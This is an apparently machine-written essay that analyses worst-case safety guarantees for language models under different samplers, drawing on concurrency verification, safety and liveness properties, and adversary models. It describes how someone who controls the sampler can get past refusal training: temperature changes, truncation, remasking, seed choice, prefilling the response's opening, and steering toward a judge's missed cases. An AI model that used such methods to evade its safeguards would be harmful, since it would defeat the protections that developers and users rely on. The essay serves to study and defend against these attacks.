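# Safety guarantees for language models under every decoding schedule

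## How a sampler turns probabilities into text, and why it resembles a scheduler

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes, for every fragment that could come next, the probability that it does. A separate program, the sampler, uses those probabilities to choose a fragment, appends it and runs the model again, until a stopping rule ends the text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and they check the training by generating answers with one sampler and counting how many are harmful. But anyone who runs the model can change the sampler without changing the model, so a count made with one sampler may not hold for another.

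Computer scientists have dealt with a similar problem for decades in programs that run side by side on one machine. A scheduler determines which program takes the next step. Nobody can guarantee the order of the steps, so a proof of correctness has to cover every order. The sampler plays much the same role in text generation, so we can ask which safety guarantees hold for every choice it could make. How close the analogy is depends on the details of both the sampler and the scheduler.

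### From scores to a token

The fragments are called tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them. For each token the model computes a raw score, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which yields positive numbers that add up to 1. No exponential is ever zero, so every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability at every step, however absurd or harmful it would be there. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the tokens before it:

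$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Nobody can inspect this distribution by listing every continuation. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5\times10^{93}$ continuations of length twenty (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

The running example is a customer-service system whose model scores four candidate next tokens: look up the order (2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). Softmax, the model's last step, turns these scores into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

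The simplest method is honest sampling, which draws each token at random with exactly the probabilities the model gives. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a segment of length 1, cut into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token. Because it looks only one token ahead, the text it builds may not be the most probable text overall. Temperature is a number $T$ by which the sampler divides all scores before softmax. A low temperature shifts probability toward the most probable tokens, and a high one evens the probabilities out. Truncation removes the least probable tokens and rescales the rest so that their probabilities sum to 1. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. Here are the four tokens' probabilities under each rule.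 The temperature figures are Hydari and Iqbal's, and the truncation figures follow from the same scores.

| Rule | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sampling ($T=1$) | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| Top-k, $k=2$ | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |
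| Greedy choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a probability is zero matters more than its exact value. Temperature can make a denial arbitrarily unlikely but never impossible, whereas truncation and greedy choice rule it out.

Truncation was introduced to improve the quality of generated prose. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p, attributed the poor quality of text sampled from the full distribution to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together holding too much of the probability. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the tail holds 3 percent of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one tail token, and the model then conditions everything later on that mistake. Aboulalaâ also reports that top-p is now the default in deployed chat systems. A sampler that cuts the tail to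 improve style also cuts any harmful openings in it, but this protection lasts only while that sampler is in use.

### Starting from blanks

Most language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and can fill them in any order. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues, 2025) describes the sampling loop. The network takes the prompt and the answer so far, and computes a probability distribution over tokens for every blank at once. The sampler picks some of the blanks and draws a token for each. The network then runs again on the fuller text and updates its predictions for the remaining blanks. The loop ends when no blanks are left.

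Each pass contains two separate operations, which *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) calls position selection and token prediction. The network supplies the distributions for token prediction, and an unmasking rule selects the positions. The rule might select the leftmost blanks, the blanks where the network's top token has the highest probability, those where the top token leads the runner-up by the most, or every blank whose top token has a probability above a threshold. If it selects several blanks in one pass, the sampler draws their tokens independently of one another. Some samplers also remask filled positions, turning them back into blanks.

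A left-to-right model defines one distribution over texts, which the sampler follows by drawing each token from the model's predicted probabilities. Turok and colleagues show that a trained masked diffusion model instead defines a family of distributions, one for each unmasking rule, even when the sampler draws every token from the predicted probabilities. The differences can be large. On Sudoku puzzles, Hong, An and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies*, gained 20.1 percent over a random filling order by changing only the order. This freedom is a problem for safety because, as Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) point out in *A2D*, refusal training inherited from left-to-right models assumes a fixed order, while masked diffusion models can produce harmful content at any position and at any step.

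### Chance, nondeterminism and the scheduler

Generating text involves two kinds of choice. When the sampler draws a token, the outcome is uncertain but its probabilities are known, so the choice is a matter of chance. When somebody sets the temperature to 2, picks an unmasking rule, or discards an answer and tries again, no probabilities are given for the decision. Verification researchers call this nondeterminism. Parker (2011), in the lecture course *Probabilistic Model Checking*, warns against modeling it with probabilities and lists typical cases: the order in which parallel components run, an unknown adversary, and parameters that the designers left open. A model's developer faces at least the last two. Averaging over a guess at how often people use each setting would produce a figure that describes no actual user.

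Whether a sampler's draws count as chance or nondeterminism can depend on who controls the seed. Samplers get their random draws from a pseudo-random number generator, and Hydari and Iqbal stress that a run with the same starting seed and the same numerical conditions gives the same text. Someone who can try different seeds and keep the result they like is therefore choosing the text, not leaving it to chance. So a guarantee that relies on random draws must state that the scheduler cannot influence them.

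The classic example of a scheduler has two processes that each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0. Each process reads the counter, then writes back that value plus 1. If one process finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 2. If both read before either writes, both write 1, and the counter ends at 1. The four steps can interleave in six ways, and four of them give the wrong answer. Yet the program may pass a thousand tests on a machine whose scheduler runs the processes one after the other. This is why people who verify concurrent programs call a program correct only if it is correct for every order of the steps.

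The standard also applies to programs that make random choices. *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (1985) analyzed the worst-case probability that such a program terminates, restricting the schedule only by fairness, which means that no process can be postponed forever. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) split a program's states into randomizing ones, where fixed probabilities govern the next step, and nondeterministic ones, where a scheduler picks the next step and may use the entire history so far. They define a program as satisfying its specification if it does so with probability 1 under all schedulers. In *The Verification of Probabilistic Systems Under Memoryless Partial-Information Policies is Hard*, de Alfaro (1999) says that nondeterminism usually has a "demonic role". In an operating system, "demonic" is a figure of speech for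 bad luck, but the owner of a sampler may actually want the harmful text.

### The form of the claim

The Markov decision process is the standard mathematical object for combining chance with nondeterminism. *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2013) defines it as a finite set of states with one marked as the start, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. A scheduler, also called a strategy, policy or adversary, is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. Once the scheduler is fixed, only chance remains, and every event has a definite probability.

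Text generation fits this definition closely. The states are partial texts, with some positions filled and others not. De Alfaro describes each step of the process as selecting first an action, with no probabilities attached, and then a successor state by chance. Aboulalaâ describes each step of a sampler similarly: it transforms the model's distribution by temperature or truncation, or leaves it unchanged, then draws from the result. The transformation therefore corresponds to the action, and the draw selects the successor state. Stopping early and starting over are further actions. For left-to-right models, this correspondence is inferred from the two descriptions and is not an established result, but it assumes only a maximum text length, which keeps the number of states finite.

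Published work on masked diffusion already treats the sampler as a scheduler. Jazbec and colleagues model generation as a Markov decision process in which the states are partly blank answers, the actions are choices of which blanks to fill, and the transitions are the network's random draws. Hong and colleagues do the same and call the unmasking rule a scheduler. Both groups wanted better answers, so they trained their schedulers on a reward for correctness. An adversarial analysis keeps the process but changes the objective. Kwiatkowska and Parker note that finding a good strategy and verifying a property against all strategies are essentially the same computation, since both require the highest or lowest probability that any strategy can reach. A method that searches for the filling order most likely to solve a math problem could therefore also search for the order most likely to produce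 a harmful text.

Writing $C$ for a class of schedulers, the claim to study has this form:

$$\text{for every scheduler } \sigma \text{ in } C:\qquad \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\text{harmful text})\le p$$

A text counts as "harmful" here if a judge, meaning a fixed procedure that takes a finished text and returns a verdict, classifies it as harmful. The bound $p$ is fixed before the scheduler is chosen, so the same $p$ must hold for every scheduler in the class. The claim is therefore equivalent to saying that the maximum harm probability over the class (strictly, its least upper bound) is at most $p$. Lecture slides from the VTSA Summer School, *Markov decision processes* (2010), present this equivalence and also consider different classes, such as all schedulers or only the fair ones.

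In an example of Parker's, a scheduler in one state may either toss a fair coin or take a step that only delays the toss. The probability of eventually seeing tails is 0.5 if the scheduler tosses at once or waits three rounds first, and 0 if it delays forever. The probability therefore ranges from 0 to 0.5 depending on the scheduler, and a safety claim concerns the upper end of that range. Enlarging the class of schedulers can raise the upper end but never lower it, so the strength of a guarantee depends on the class it covers. Classes differ in what a scheduler may see, what it may do and what it must do.

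Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one with public parameters) also runs the sampler, and so controls every sampling choice that a hosted service would otherwise make. A replacement sampler can be small. Jazbec and colleagues trained one for the openly released models LLaDA and Dream that was less than 0.01 percent of the models' size, and they left the models unchanged.

### A toy model

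A model small enough to compute by hand illustrates the claim. It responds to one harmful request in two steps with two options each, so it can produce four texts. Each step stands for a sentence or so of real text. The model opens with a refusal with probability 0.98 and with compliance ("Sure, here is how") with probability 0.02. After a refusal, it stops with probability 0.99 and gives the harmful answer anyway with probability 0.01. After compliance, it gives the harmful answer with probability 0.90 and refuses with probability 0.10.

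| Opening | Then | Probability under honest sampling | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | stops | 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702 | harmless |
| Refusal | harmful answer | 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 | harmful |
| Compliance | harmful answer | 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.0180 | harmful |
| Compliance | refuses | 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0020 | harmless |

Honest sampling therefore gives harm with probability 0.018 + 0.0098 = 0.0278. A little over a third of this probability comes from answers that begin by refusing, so checking only the opening words would miss that part. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines the same quantity for real models and calls it harmful reachability, the probability that the judge finds a continuation harmful when it is sampled from the model up to some fixed length. Computing it exactly is infeasible at real vocabulary sizes, so the paper approximates it on a limited tree of high-probability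 continuations.

Greedy decoding chooses the refusal (0.98 against 0.02) and then stops (0.99 against 0.01), so the probability of harm is exactly 0. An evaluator who ran the toy model greedily ten thousand times would see the same polite refusal every time, while sampling from the model's own probabilities would produce around 278 harmful answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that academic safety benchmarks commonly use greedy decoding, which can hide low-probability harmful behavior.

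If $C$ contains only greedy choice, the toy model satisfies the claim with $p=0$. If $C$ also contains honest sampling, the smallest bound that holds is $p=0.0278$, although the model's six probabilities are unchanged.

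## Which requirements on a model's output are safety properties

Nobody can test every sampler in a large class, so a claim about all of them needs a proof, and the kind of proof depends on the requirement. Researchers who verify concurrent programs divide requirements into safety properties and liveness properties. "Safety" is a technical term here, and a safety property need not have anything to do with harm. For example, "the text never contains the letter q" is a safety property.

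### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) informally distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. These generalize two older properties of single programs: partial correctness, which means that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and termination, which means that it does stop. Each needs its own proof, because a program that runs forever is partially correct, and a program that stops with a wrong answer still terminates. Lamport later described safety as what a program may do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

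Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. Let $\rho$ be a run and $\rho_{\le i}$ its first $i$ states, and let $\alpha$ stand for any finite sequence of states and $\beta$ for any infinite one. Then a property $P$ is

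$$\text{a safety property if}\quad \forall \rho\notin P\;\;\exists i\;\;\forall\beta:\;\rho_{\le i}\,\beta\notin P$$

$$\text{a liveness property if}\quad \forall\alpha\;\;\exists\beta:\;\alpha\beta\in P$$

Every run that violates a safety property therefore has a bad beginning, a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property has no bad beginnings, because every finite stretch can be continued so that the run satisfies the property. The continuation can be any sequence of states, including one that the program could never produce, so the classification depends only on the requirement. An evaluator can attach a finite record of a run to a bug report. Such a record can show that a safety property failed, but showing a liveness failure takes an infinite record (Tripakis 2019, *Formal Specification*).

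Many requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "the text stays harmless until a refusal appears, and a refusal does appear". Tripakis splits requirements of this form into a safety part (nothing harmful comes before a refusal, if there ever is one) and a liveness part (a refusal eventually comes). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

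To prove this for a property $P$, let $\bar P$ contain every run that has no bad beginning for $P$. Then $\bar P$ is a safety property that contains $P$. Let $L$ contain the runs in $P$ together with all the runs outside $\bar P$, so that the intersection of $\bar P$ and $L$ is $P$. To see that $L$ is a liveness property, take any finite beginning. If it is bad for $P$, all its continuations lie outside $\bar P$ and hence in $L$. Otherwise, some continuation lies in $P$ and hence in $L$.

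### Invariants

The distinction matters because safety and liveness properties need different proofs. For liveness, Alpern and Schneider point to well-foundedness arguments, which typically rely on a quantity that shrinks as the program runs but cannot shrink forever. For safety, they point to invariants. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves, so it holds in every state the program can reach.

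In Lamport's example, two processes share a buffer with room for $b$ messages. A producer adds messages, a consumer removes them, and the number of messages must stay between 0 and $b$. Lamport attaches a condition to each point in each process, relating the processes' counters to the number of messages. He then checks that the conditions hold at the start and that no single step of either process breaks any of them, without listing the orders in which the steps could happen. The work grows with the number of different steps, but the result covers every order because he has checked every step the scheduler can pick.

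The scheduler in this example may even run the same process forever. Lamport remarks that a proof of liveness must use a fairness assumption to exclude such runs, but that they do not affect safety.

A condition can hold in every state a sampler can reach and still fail a check of single steps. Suppose a sampler must never write the phrase "red key", which consists of two tokens. It keeps a flag, turns it on after writing "red", turns it off after any other token, and blocks "key" while the flag is on. The condition "the text does not contain 'red key'" then holds in every state the sampler can reach. But the one-step check covers every state that satisfies the condition, including one the sampler never reaches, where the text ends in "red" and the flag is off. From that state the sampler could write "key", so the check fails.

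The proof works with a stronger condition, which is that the text does not contain "red key" and the flag is on whenever the text ends in "red". This condition holds for the empty text, every permitted token preserves it, and it implies the original requirement. A condition with these three properties is called an inductive invariant for the requirement. Finding one is usually the hardest part of a safety proof, and it can then serve as a target for training or for a filter.

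### Sorting requirements on a text

These definitions do not mention language models, so the classifications below are inferences from the definitions, not published results. The first case is text written from left to right.

"The text never contains a listed string" is a safety property because no later token can remove the string once it appears. A list of whole words is harder to handle. If the list bans "bomb", a text that ends in those four letters may continue with "ard" and become harmless. The requirement is still a safety property, but the bad beginning is complete only when a space, a punctuation mark or the end of the text follows those letters.

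Checking also takes less computation when violations are irreversible. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that bounds the probability that a model's response passes a given check. In one example, the model writes shell commands, and any response that contains `rm` or `chmod` fails. Following the likely responses to the end takes eight runs of the model. Counting a response as failed as soon as a forbidden command appears reduces this to five and lowers the upper bound on the probability of an acceptable response from 0.91 to 0.83.

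"The model eventually refuses" is a liveness property. A model could satisfy it by writing out complete instructions for something dangerous and then refusing. A scheduler can violate it by stopping the text before the model refuses. Real texts end, so in a particular system some beginnings rule out a later refusal. The requirement is still a liveness property because Alpern and Schneider's definition allows continuations that the system cannot produce.

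Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The model refuses within $k$ tokens" is a safety property, because $k$ tokens without a refusal are a bad beginning. Tripakis draws the same contrast between "every request eventually gets a response", which is liveness, and "every request gets a response at the next step", which is safety. Every real system has a maximum length, so "eventually" can always become "within the maximum length". The requirement is then formally a safety property, but with a limit of several thousand tokens, a violation may not be certain until long after the harmful text has appeared.

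"The first words are a refusal" is also a safety property, and it is easy to check because only the first few tokens matter. But it is the wrong requirement, because a model can refuse and then comply, as the toy model sometimes does. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) built a guard model that checks responses while another model writes them. They count a response as unsafe if it declines and then explains the procedure anyway. Responses that partly refuse and partly comply make up 7.0 percent of the 478,532 in their main training set. They generated these responses deliberately, using some models whose safety training had been weakened, so the figure does not measure how often deployed models behave this way. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) includes test cases in which background information or disclaimers come before the unsafe part, to see whether they delay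 detection.

The hardest requirement to classify is "the text as a whole is not harmful", because a later sentence can excuse an earlier one. A later sentence can also make an innocent beginning harmful, but this causes no difficulty, since the bad beginning then ends with that sentence. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how to overdose", a phrase that a guard may block at the last word even though the passage is about preventing overdoses. In tests on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, a small guard caused wrongful refusals in 28.7 percent of cases, and in 7.2 percent after the addition of a step that predicts how the text will continue. A guard more than ten times larger, without that step, had a rate of 11.4 percent. Evidently, verdicts on beginnings differ from verdicts on whole texts often enough to matter.

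There are at least three ways to deal with this. One is to judge only finished texts and require that the model never finish with a harmful one. This requirement has the same form as partial correctness, which Alpern and Schneider list among the safety properties, and the model violates it at the moment it finishes a harmful text. But if the scheduler can stop the text anywhere, every partial text is a possible finished text. The requirement then holds against all such schedulers only if the judge would accept every partial text the model can produce, including one that stops just before the excusing sentence.

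Lenin and colleagues mark the onset of harm, meaning the first character of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe. Their guard latches its verdict, so once it classifies a response as unsafe, the response stays unsafe whatever follows. Latching makes harmfulness a safety property by definition, but some texts then count as violations even though a reader of the whole text would accept them. The approach also requires knowing where the harm begins, and the *SingProbe* report points out that labels for completed responses do not include this information.

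Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, keep the judge for completed responses and give each beginning a number instead of a verdict, namely the average harmfulness of its likely continuations:

$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim q}\big[\,\mathcal O(x,\,y_{\le t}\,\tilde y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ the response so far, $\tilde y$ a continuation drawn from the distribution $q$, and $\mathcal O$ the judge's score between 0 and 1. Averaging the score over continuations avoids giving every beginning the verdict on the finished response, which would mark words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever a harmful answer opened with them. But the average depends on how continuations are sampled. Kavumba and colleagues estimate it from sixteen continuations, four from each of four models, at temperature 0.7. A scheduler that chooses tokens could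 steer toward a harmful continuation that never appears among the sixteen, so a value near 0 predicts little harm in ordinary use but doesn't guarantee safety against an adversary.

### Filling in any order

A model that writes from left to right produces the beginning of the text at the beginning of the run, but a masked diffusion model can fill in positions in any order. For a masked diffusion model, the counterpart of a bad beginning is a partial text that violates the requirement however the sampler fills the remaining blanks. The definitions of safety and liveness still apply, because they concern sequences of states and not the order of words.

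The decoding schedule changes when a violation becomes certain. For example, a left-to-right sampler determines whether "a refusal appears within the first $k$ positions" after $k$ tokens. If the sampler fills those positions last, the requirement remains undecided until nearly the final pass, and by then later positions may already contain a full set of instructions. Words like "before" also become ambiguous. "Nothing harmful comes before the refusal" could refer to earlier positions in the text or to earlier passes of the sampler, and a sampler could satisfy either version while violating the other.

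If filled positions stay filled, later passes cannot repair a partial text that already violates a requirement, but remasking makes repair possible. Suppose a forbidden phrase appears on pass 10, the sampler blanks it on pass 11, and the finished text is clean. This run satisfies the requirement "the finished text does not contain the phrase" but violates "at no pass did the partial text contain the phrase", and no later pass can undo that violation. The second requirement is stricter, and it is the sensible one for open-weight models, whose users can copy out any intermediate text.

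Remasking also affects whether the sampler finishes the text. Without it, a sampler that fills at least one blank per pass completes an answer with $n$ blanks in at most $n$ passes. This is a deadline, so finishing on time is a safety property. With unlimited remasking, the sampler can fill and blank the same position forever. Finishing then has no deadline and becomes a liveness property, which only a restriction on the scheduler can guarantee.

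### Three forms of guarantee

A guarantee about harm under every schedule can mean several things. For schedulers $\sigma$ and $\tau$ in a class $C$, finished texts $w$ and a fixed bound $p$, three of them are:

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| No harm | If $\Pr^{\sigma}(w)>0$ for some $\sigma$ in $C$, then $w$ is harmless |
| Bounded harm | $\Pr^{\sigma}(\text{harmful text})\le p$ for every $\sigma$ in $C$ |
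| Equal distributions | $\Pr^{\sigma}(w)=\Pr^{\tau}(w)$ for every $\sigma$ and $\tau$ in $C$ and every $w$ |

The "no harm" requirement applies to each run separately. A single run that ends in a harmful text violates it, and an inductive invariant can prove that a system meets it. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such requirements trace properties, where a trace is a run. A system satisfies a trace property if all its runs do, so removing runs cannot cause a violation. A scheduler that settles open choices only removes runs. Therefore, if no run produces harm when all the choices are open, none does under any particular scheduler.

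"Bounded harm" is different because one harmful answer may not violate it. If $p$ is 0.03, the toy model meets the requirement under honest sampling, even though it gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0278. Clarkson and Schneider's example of such a requirement is a limit on a system's mean response time over all runs, where whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. To check bounded harm, an evaluator needs the whole distribution of texts under each schedule. Each schedule can still pass or fail separately, because $p$ is the same for all of them.

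"Equal distributions" compares the texts produced under different schedules with each other, not with an outside number, so no schedule can pass or fail by itself. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on a system's whole set of runs hyperproperties. Formally, a trace property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, each of which is a behavior the requirement allows a system to have. Bounded harm is also a hyperproperty by this definition, but only equal distributions compares schedules with each other.

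Among Clarkson and Schneider's examples, the closest to the requirement of equal distributions is probabilistic noninterference, a property from computer security. It requires that the events visible to a user without clearance have the same probabilities whatever the secret data are. If the schedule replaces the secret data and the finished text replaces the visible events, this becomes the requirement of equal distributions, under which nobody could learn anything about the schedule by reading the texts. Clarkson and Schneider show that when the number of states is finite, a violation of probabilistic noninterference always has finite evidence. The same should hold for texts of limited length, where the evidence would be a single text whose probability differs between two schedules.

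Unlike a trace property, a hyperproperty can fail when some of a system's runs are removed. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, without specifying how it chooses. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy requiring them to be independent of the secret. But if a scheduler always chooses the secret bit, every output reveals the secret. A list of the texts a model could produce likewise cannot show that two output distributions are equal, since temperatures 0.5 and 2 allow the same texts but give them different probabilities.

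The guarantees also differ in strength. No harm implies bounded harm for every $p$, including 0. The equal-distributions requirement implies neither, since a model that gives dangerous instructions every time, whatever order it fills the blanks in, can satisfy it. It is useful because, if it holds for a class of samplers, a harm rate measured with one of them applies to all of them. It cannot hold for a class that contains both greedy choice and sampling from the model's probabilities, since only greedy choice produces the same text every time. The requirement is therefore realistic only when the scheduler controls the order in which blanks are filled but not how tokens are drawn. Even then it may fail, as Turok and colleagues' result about unmasking rules shows.

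### The judge

The no-harm and bounded-harm requirements both depend on a judge that decides whether a response is harmful. The equal-distributions requirement needs a judge only when it is used to draw conclusions about harm. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees are relative to the judge they choose, which they call an oracle. The judge can be a string match, a program that analyzes code, a trained classifier or another language model, but it must always give the same verdict on the same response, because random verdicts would add randomness that the guarantee does not cover.

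The choice of judge can also determine how early a violation becomes certain. Wadhwa and colleagues use three judges. Their toxicity judge rejects a response if a classifier scores any prefix of it at 0.5 or more, so by definition, later text cannot undo a violation. Their judge for insecure code checks for dangerous patterns, which remain in the code whatever follows. Their judge for leaked email addresses evaluates only completed responses. A different toxicity threshold would define a different property, and a proof for one threshold would not carry over to a stricter one.

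A poor judge can make a model's safety look independent of the schedule. Lenin and colleagues found that their guard's verdicts, after its first round of training, depended mostly on the prompt and little on the response. It averaged a respectable 72.8 out of 100 on six benchmarks, but when they gave it pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, it got only 13.9 percent of the pairs right. A judge that ignored the response completely would give every answer to a prompt the same verdict, so the measured probability of harm for that prompt would be the same under every schedule, either 0 or 1.

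Better judges still make mistakes, and an adversarial scheduler makes those mistakes more serious than a benchmark suggests. A benchmark measures the judge's error rate on a fixed collection of texts, but a scheduler that can choose among a model's possible texts may select the ones that the judge wrongly accepts. If a judge misses one in ten thousand harmful texts, a scheduler that finds a missed text can produce it every time, and the proved bound on texts that the judge classifies as harmful will still hold.

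## What a scheduler may see, may do and must do

A judge's rare mistakes matter most when someone can steer toward them, but many language model users have little control over the sampler. Limiting what a scheduler can see and choose can lower the maximum probability of harm. Preventing it from postponing some choices forever does almost nothing to lower that probability, although this is the usual remedy when a concurrent program gets stuck.

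### What it may see

Computer scientists who design randomized algorithms for networks rank schedulers by how much they can observe. Aspnes's *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* surveys algorithms that get several computers to agree on one value while a scheduler, which Aspnes calls the adversary, controls which computer acts next. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee agreement if even one computer may fail without the others detecting it. The algorithms therefore flip coins, and their performance depends on how much the scheduler can observe about the flips.

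The strong adversary sees everything that has happened so far, including past coin flips, each computer's internal state and the contents of each message, but it cannot predict future flips. The content-oblivious adversary sees which operations the computers carried out but not the values they read or wrote, so it must make the same choice after any two histories with the same operations. The oblivious adversary cannot tell operations apart and chooses only which computer acts next.

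The argument for weaker adversaries is that delays in a real network rarely depend on a message's contents. *Efficient asynchronous consensus with the value-oblivious adversary scheduler* (1996) makes a similar argument for a scheduler that knows the full history of a run except the values the processors handle. Aspnes remarks that nature is probably not malicious enough to require the strong adversary. That is reasonable when the scheduler represents clock speeds and network traffic, but not when it represents someone who downloaded a model to get harmful text out of it.

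The ranking carries over to decoding, although this is an inference and not a published result. An oblivious scheduler follows a filling order fixed in advance, such as left to right. A strong adversary picks the next position based on the tokens already in the text. Many samplers for masked diffusion models fall between the two because they pick positions by the model's confidence, meaning the probability of its top token at each blank.

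A confidence rule uses more information than the content-oblivious adversary has, because the model computes its confidence from the tokens already in place. That adversary sees only the list of operations. In a network, the list gives the scheduler some information, because a computer's next operation can depend on a coin flip. In plain unmasking, every operation is "fill position $i$", and the scheduler picked $i$ itself. A deterministic scheduler that saw only this list would therefore learn nothing from it and would fill the positions in a fixed order.

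The toy model shows how much this can reveal. Suppose a scheduler may use either honest sampling or greedy choice at each of the two steps. If it sees nothing, it has to fix both choices in advance, and the most harmful plan is honest sampling throughout, with a harm probability of 0.0278. If it can read the opening, it does better. After a refusal it samples honestly, which leaves a 1 percent chance of harm, and after compliance it chooses greedily, which makes harm certain:

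$$0.98\times0.01+0.02\times1=0.0298$$

A scheduler that sees only the model's confidence can do equally well. The top option has probability 0.99 after a refusal and 0.90 after compliance, so the scheduler can tell from this number alone which opening the model wrote. It is therefore prudent to treat a confidence rule as a strong adversary when making a worst-case claim.

A bound that holds against the strong adversary also holds against every scheduler that sees less, so the strong adversary is a convenient default. This choice may also make the analysis easier, since De Alfaro proved that verification is computationally hard for memoryless schedulers with only partial information. But the bound may be higher than necessary for schedulers that see less.

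Someone who sets the random number generator's seed knows more than even the strong adversary, because they can compute every future draw.

### What it may do

A scheduler's possible powers, roughly from weakest to strongest, are these:

- choosing which positions to fill, with honest draws for the tokens
- setting the temperature and the truncation
- discarding a text and trying again, or remasking part of it
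- picking tokens freely inside a truncated set
- picking any token at all, including the opening words

The order is only rough, since control over positions doesn't include control over temperature, or vice versa. Free choice of tokens includes all the other powers, at least as far as the finished text is concerned, because a scheduler that has it can do its own random sampling and so imitate any temperature, truncation or retry rule.

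The toy model writes from left to right, so the scheduler cannot choose positions. For several of the scheduler's other powers, the highest probability of harm is easy to calculate.

| Power | Highest probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None (honest sampling) | 0.0278 |
| One temperature, at most 2, for the whole text | 0.174 |
| A separate temperature, at most 2, for each step | 0.205 |
| Free choice within the top-p set, $p=0.95$ | 0 |
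| Free choice within the top-p set, $p=0.99$ | 1 |
| Free choice of any token | 1 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces the odds between two options with their square root. Odds of 49:1 for refusal over compliance become 7:1, so the model complies one time in eight instead of one in fifty. A scheduler that can change the temperature between steps will raise it for the opening and, if the model complies, lower it to nearly zero so that the model continues with the answer.

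Without a cap on the temperature, no worst scheduler exists. Raising the temperature brings the opening closer to even odds but never all the way, so the probability of harm approaches 0.75 without reaching it. Aspnes mentions the same difficulty with worst-case adversaries and gives the same remedy, which is to use the least upper bound. Real models behave differently at high temperatures because most of the tens of thousands of tokens they can choose from would turn the text into gibberish. Their most dangerous temperature is therefore probably a moderate one.

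The two top-p rows differ in whether the sampler's opening set includes compliance. Refusal has probability 0.98 at the opening. At $p=0.95$ it is therefore the only member of the set, and after a refusal, stopping is the only member. At $p=0.99$ the opening set also contains compliance, so a scheduler that picks freely from the set can always get the harmful answer, even though the model prefers refusal by 49 to 1.

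A scheduler that can read tokens and remask them without limit can redraw a position until a particular token appears, which is nearly as powerful as choosing the token freely. An oblivious scheduler with the same power to remask cannot do this, because it cannot see which tokens to discard. A class of schedulers therefore needs limits on both what its schedulers can see and what they can do.

Control over the opening words of a response is enough to defeat refusal. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) obtained harmful responses this way from all 50 open-weight models they tested.

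### Who holds which power

Companies that sell access to closed models have taken most of these powers away from their customers. Developers usually reach these models through an API, a programming interface that accepts a prompt and some settings and returns a response. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. A request returns an error if it supplies the opening words of the response, which is known as prefilling, or forces the model to call a tool.

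For an earlier model in the same series, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page gives exact limits. Temperature must be unset or 1, top-p must be unset or at least 0.99 but below 1, and top-k is unavailable. This is close to honest sampling, but small changes can add up over a long text. Cutting 1 percent of the probability at a step multiplies the probability of each remaining token by 1/0.99. The probability of a given 100-token text can therefore rise by a factor of up to 2.7, and that of a 500-token text by a factor of up to 152. These figures assume that the sampler cuts the full 1 percent at every step and never cuts a token of the text, so actual increases should be much smaller.

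OpenAI's API has a similar restriction. According to LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many companies' models, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature setting while reasoning is on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning levels from low to max but none that turns reasoning off, so it seems developers cannot set the temperature at all.

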